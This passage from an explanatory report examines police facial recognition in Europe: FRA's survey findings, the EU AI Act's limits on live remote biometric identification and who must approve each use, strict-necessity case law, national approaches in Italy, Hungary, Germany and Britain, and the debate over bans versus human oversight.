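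FRA surveyed people at events and in public squares, who are not a random sample of Europeans, so the 29% does not have the margin of error of about three percentage points that a random sample would give. The survey would have missed people who already avoid such places, and it may have reached unusually sociable or politically active people. Some people who say that something could put them off might also go anyway. David Reichel, one of the authors, acknowledges that the survey was small but thinks it gives a good picture of how people feel. It shows that the worry is common among the people FRA asked, but not how many demonstrators stay away.

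Even a much smaller effect would deter more people than match review can help. If 2% of 10,000 people planning to demonstrate stayed away, 200 people would not exercise their right to protest. At the invented station's false alert rate, the software would wrongly flag one of the 10,000. A wrongful arrest can be far worse than missing a march, so comparing the two numbers does not show which harm is greater. But a police force that counts only false alerts will overlook the 200 people who stayed away.

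FRA's report covers France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy and the Netherlands. Interempresas' *La Agencia Europea de los Derechos Fundamentales reclama más controles* also counts seven countries, but Biometric Update's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* lists case studies from six, omitting Ireland. FRA consulted police forces, technology suppliers, data protection authorities, ombudsman offices and others. It found that some countries still lack the necessary rules and supervisory authorities, that safeguards vary between countries, and that the police disclose little about which techniques they use. Reichel accepts that some operations require secrecy, but argues that openness would increase public trust.

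FRA considers the technology useful for fighting crime and finding missing people, and asks member states to set strict legal rules on when and how police may use it, according to ABC Color's *La UE alerta de la poca transparencia y regulación* (2026). It wants these limits at the outset because exceptional measures can quickly start to feel routine, but it does not call for a complete ban.

### The ban on live police use

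The AI Act bans real-time RBI by police in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains the ban using the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices. The Commission published these guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban took effect, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. They are separate from the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, and neither set is binding.

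The ban applies only if a system identifies people remotely, works in real time, operates in a publicly accessible space and serves law enforcement. A stadium counts as publicly accessible even though it is privately owned and spectators need a ticket. The ban does not cover a supermarket that scans customers to protect its own goods, or a search of yesterday's recordings, but the Act treats both as high-risk uses.

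Police may use live systems for three purposes:

- to search for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing persons
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to locate or identify someone suspected of a listed serious crime, if it carries a maximum prison sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

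The list of crimes includes murder, rape and armed robbery, but not ordinary theft. Even for a listed crime, the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the guidelines as relaxing this limit for terrorist threats.

Under these limits, an EU police force could not copy the deployment in Perth, where a van searched for everyone on a list that included people with outstanding warrants for any offence. A French or Dutch force with a watchlist as long as the Metropolitan Police's would have to show that every person on it fitted an exception, which seems practically impossible. The superintendent at the invented station would probably have to replace the general watchlist with a short list for a particular search.

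### Who has to approve the use

The exceptions apply only in member states that have passed a law allowing police to use them, and a state may adopt all, some or none. Without such a law, police may not scan anyone live in public, even to find a kidnapped child.

Next, the police must assess the effects on fundamental rights. Under Article 27, this assessment has to describe:

- how, for how long and how often they will use the system
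- which groups of people it will affect and what harm it could cause them
- who will oversee the system and how the police will reduce the risks.

The police must complete the assessment before they deploy the system, so they cannot write it afterwards as a justification. They must also register the system in an EU database, although in urgent cases they may start before registering, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. The public cannot see police entries in this database, so registration does little to reduce the secrecy that FRA criticises. The police also write the assessment themselves, so it may be too favourable. At the station, a useful assessment would compare the 40,000 daily scans with the number of people the police expect to find, and explain why they could not find them in another way.

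A judge or an independent administrative authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police may start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. This comes late for passers-by, because the police may have scanned a crowd for a day before anyone outside the force looked at the request.

In Prokuratuur, a 2021 case about access to telephone data, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that a public prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to approve that access. By the same reasoning, a police commander could not approve a live scan. British Transport Police lets the officer in overall charge of a deployment authorise it, which would not meet the Act's standard of independence.

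In Baum and Laux's terms, the parliament and the judge are gates, since the police may not normally start without them. But a judge who hears only from the police, and has an hour to decide, may approve almost every request, as a tired operator confirms almost every match. This could show up in the annual reports that national authorities send to the Commission, which under the Act must state how many requests judges decided and with what result. A high approval rate would not prove carelessness, since police who expect a strict judge may submit only strong requests.

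From December 2027, Article 26(10) sets looser rules for searches of recorded images. If the police use RBI to search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they need approval from a judge or an administrative authority whose decision a court can review. They may request it up to 48 hours after the search. They need no outside approval to identify an unknown suspect for the first time if they rely on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

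| Use | Who approves it under the AI Act | If it is urgent | When the rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police scan a public place live | Judge or independent administrative authority | Police ask within 24 hours | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Police search recordings for a particular suspect or convicted person | Judge or administrative authority subject to court review | Police ask within 48 hours | From 2 December 2027 |
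| Police search an archive to name an unknown suspect | Nobody outside the police | Not relevant | From 2 December 2027 |
| A shop scans its customers | Nobody outside the shop | Not relevant | From 2 December 2027 |

The third row probably covers much of what police do. The detective who searches an archive with a picture of the suitcase thief is trying to identify an unknown suspect, so no judge has to approve the search. This makes sense when the picture clearly shows the theft, because a judge would have little to add. The exemption leaves more room for abuse when the picture shows a crowd and the police decide who in it is a potential suspect.

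The Act requires each such search to be strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence. It also bars untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a real threat of a crime or a particular missing person. The Ulm officer could argue that his search had a link to a criminal proceeding, but he would find it harder to explain why the names of four uninvolved people were strictly necessary for investigating a break-in. Member states may pass stricter laws.

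The shop in the last row does not even have to do the fundamental rights assessment, which Article 27 mainly requires of public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers. It still has to comply with the GDPR, which requires a legal basis and an assessment of the data protection risks, but nobody has to agree in advance that scanning every customer is a reasonable response to shoplifting.

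### What "strictly necessary" requires

Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive lets police process biometric data to identify someone only where strictly necessary. It already applies to searches of recorded images, whereas Article 26(10) of the AI Act does not yet apply.

The CJEU explained the requirement in January 2023 in a Bulgarian case. A woman whom the police had accused of taking part in tax fraud refused to let them take her fingerprints, photograph and DNA. Bulgarian law required this for everyone accused of an intentional offence that the state prosecutes. The CJEU held that a law may not order this systematically unless the police have to show that the data are strictly necessary for a specific purpose and that no less intrusive measure would achieve it.

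The case concerned people whom the police already suspected. A live scan also processes the faces of people whom nobody suspects, so it should be at least as hard to justify. At the station, the superintendent would have to explain why officers could not find a wanted man at his home, through his phone or by watching his usual train. The lower cost of using cameras would not be enough. Biometric Update reports that a data protection authority that took part in FRA's research similarly warned against replacing "old-fashioned police work because it's convenient".

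The strict necessity requirement is harder to apply before anyone knows whether a system works. The railway trial by British Transport Police, for example, found nobody on the watchlist. A measure that finds nobody can hardly be strictly necessary, but the force could not have known the result in advance. Judges could first approve a short trial with volunteers on the watchlist, like the one in Berlin, and refuse later requests if the police had no results to show.

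### National choices

Italy has used its freedom under the AI Act to allow live identification. A decree that came into force around the beginning of October 2026 lets the police use it in public to prevent specific threats or search for missing persons. The decree supplies the national rules without which the Act's exceptions have no effect. Biometric Update describes it as amending the Act, which a national decree cannot do. If Biometric Update's summary is complete, Italy has not adopted the exception for locating suspects in serious crimes.

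Under the decree, the police must create a separate database for each event and delete it when the legal time limit expires. They may not add capabilities beyond earlier authorisations or collect images by scraping the web. Limiting each database to one event makes it harder to turn a search for a missing girl into a permanent watchlist. The decree also covers searches of recorded images to fight crime, so the police can still search footage of a demonstration later if they have kept it.

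In March 2025, Hungary's parliament changed the law to ban events such as Pride marches on the grounds of protecting children, and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Those people risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. Attending a banned march is not on the AI Act's list of serious crimes, so the police could not lawfully have scanned the crowd live to find participants. A later search of photographs would fall outside the Act's ban on live scanning, although strict necessity under the directive would still apply. Match review would not protect the marchers, because a careful reviewer would only make sure that the right person was fined.

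TechRadar's *The end of anonymous protest* reports that Hungarian authorities used biometric scanning at the Budapest Pride march in June 2025, but this is disputable. The police announced afterwards that they would not fine participants. The march drew a record crowd, which organisers put at well over 100,000. Threats of identification therefore do not always keep people away, and may even draw people who want to protest against them. The size of the crowd does not show who stayed at home, such as a teacher who feared for their job.

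Germany's governing parties proposed in July 2026 to let the federal police compare live images from surveillance cameras with biometric data (*Bundespolizei soll biometrische Gesichtserkennung erhalten* (2026)). The federal police guard railway stations, so the proposal resembles the invented example. Germany's data protection authorities had warned in September 2024 that facial recognition in public spaces interferes deeply with the rights of many people. Their chairman, Alexander Roßnagel, said the technology needs a specific legal basis within the limits of EU law and the German constitution, according to Biometric Update's *Europol report highlights FRT's role in policing as civil rights concerns intensify*.

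Britain is outside the EU and has no equivalent of Article 5. Big Brother Watch expects the government to propose rules on facial recognition in its Police Reform Bill. Police could go on scanning until the planned independent body paused them, whereas in the EU a judge decides before scanning starts. The British body could follow results across all police forces, so it might notice something that a judge, who sees one request at a time, would miss. EU countries could use both a judge and a body of this kind.

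### Should the police use it at all?

Campaigners for a ban argue that the harm begins with the scan. *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance* (Jakubowska and Naranjo, 2020) sets out the demands of EDRi, a European network of digital rights organisations, against untargeted mass processing of biometric data in public spaces. In June 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor went further in one respect, jointly calling for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces, which would have covered shops as well as police. The European Parliament voted in 2023 for a ban without exceptions on live identification, but the member states' governments insisted on some exceptions. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* had already warned that the governments' position could be a first step towards a legal basis for such surveillance.

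Opponents of a ban can reply that it has victims too. If someone abducts a child and boards a train, live facial recognition at the next ten stations might find them within minutes, and any slower method would be too late. Supporters can answer that a government could use the same cameras to look for demonstrators as soon as it changed the law. Hungary's law makes this fear more plausible. But searching recordings from ordinary cameras afterwards creates much of the same danger, so a ban on live use alone would not remove it.

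Chloé Berthélémy of EDRi told TechRadar that there is "no salient difference" in human rights terms between live and later identification. She is right that a protester gains little if the police identify them on Tuesday instead of Monday. Later searches can also reach back to any event for which footage survives. But a live scan always processes the face of everyone who passes, which could mean 40,000 commuters, whereas a search with one picture of a thief does not. The purpose and the number of people searched for matter more than the delay, and later searches can also be indiscriminate, as in Ulm.

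Police forces and most governments prefer to allow use with safeguards. The Home Office's assessment, for example, lets immigration officers search only for people they cannot reasonably find by less intrusive means, and requires an identity check after each alert. FRA's position is similar, though it asks for much stricter national laws than some countries have. The AI Act largely adopts this approach, which avoids the drawbacks of a complete ban.

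Safeguards protect people only if someone enforces them. FRA's study of the Law Enforcement Directive found problems with the role and resources of data protection officers, who are supposed to advise the police and monitor compliance. In Britain, most police forces could not show that they had done the required audits of archive searches, and British Transport Police extended a trial that had found nobody. These failures suggest asking a government that promises safeguards how often anyone has refused or stopped a deployment, though they do not prove that safeguards cannot work.

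In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. As a result, he argued, the policies can make matters worse by giving governments a reason to adopt flawed or controversial systems and letting agencies and suppliers shift blame onto the human overseers.

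The evidence on facial recognition supports much of Green's argument. In experiments, people missed many of a machine's errors, and the British government responded to findings of bias in its police software by pointing to human review. But the argument is weaker against oversight that demonstrably works. A police force that plants known false matches and finds that its reviewers reject 90% of them has a real safeguard against wrongful stops. Using that result to justify scanning a demonstration would still be misleading, because the reviewers don't protect the demonstrators' privacy. Removing the review requirement would not help unless governments also stopped using the systems.

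Green proposes that a public agency should have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that its planned oversight works, and that the public or its representatives should review and approve the proposal before the agency goes ahead. RAND Europe, a research institute, has similarly recommended that security agencies justify the need for a technology before acquiring it and build in independent oversight (Biometric Update's *RAND warns security biometrics, digital ID can become tools for targeting*). RAND's report draws partly on interviews with 13 practitioners and experts, so it offers informed advice but does not test whether the approach works.

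Green's proposal would require the police, before cameras went up at the station, to publish their reviewers' results and their reasons for scanning commuters. The AI Act requires a judge's approval and an assessment, but neither has to include proof that reviewers catch false matches. Requiring that proof would be a useful reform. Public approval is a less dependable safeguard for minorities, since Hungary's elected parliament passed a law against Pride marches. The marchers would also need a court that could overrule the majority.
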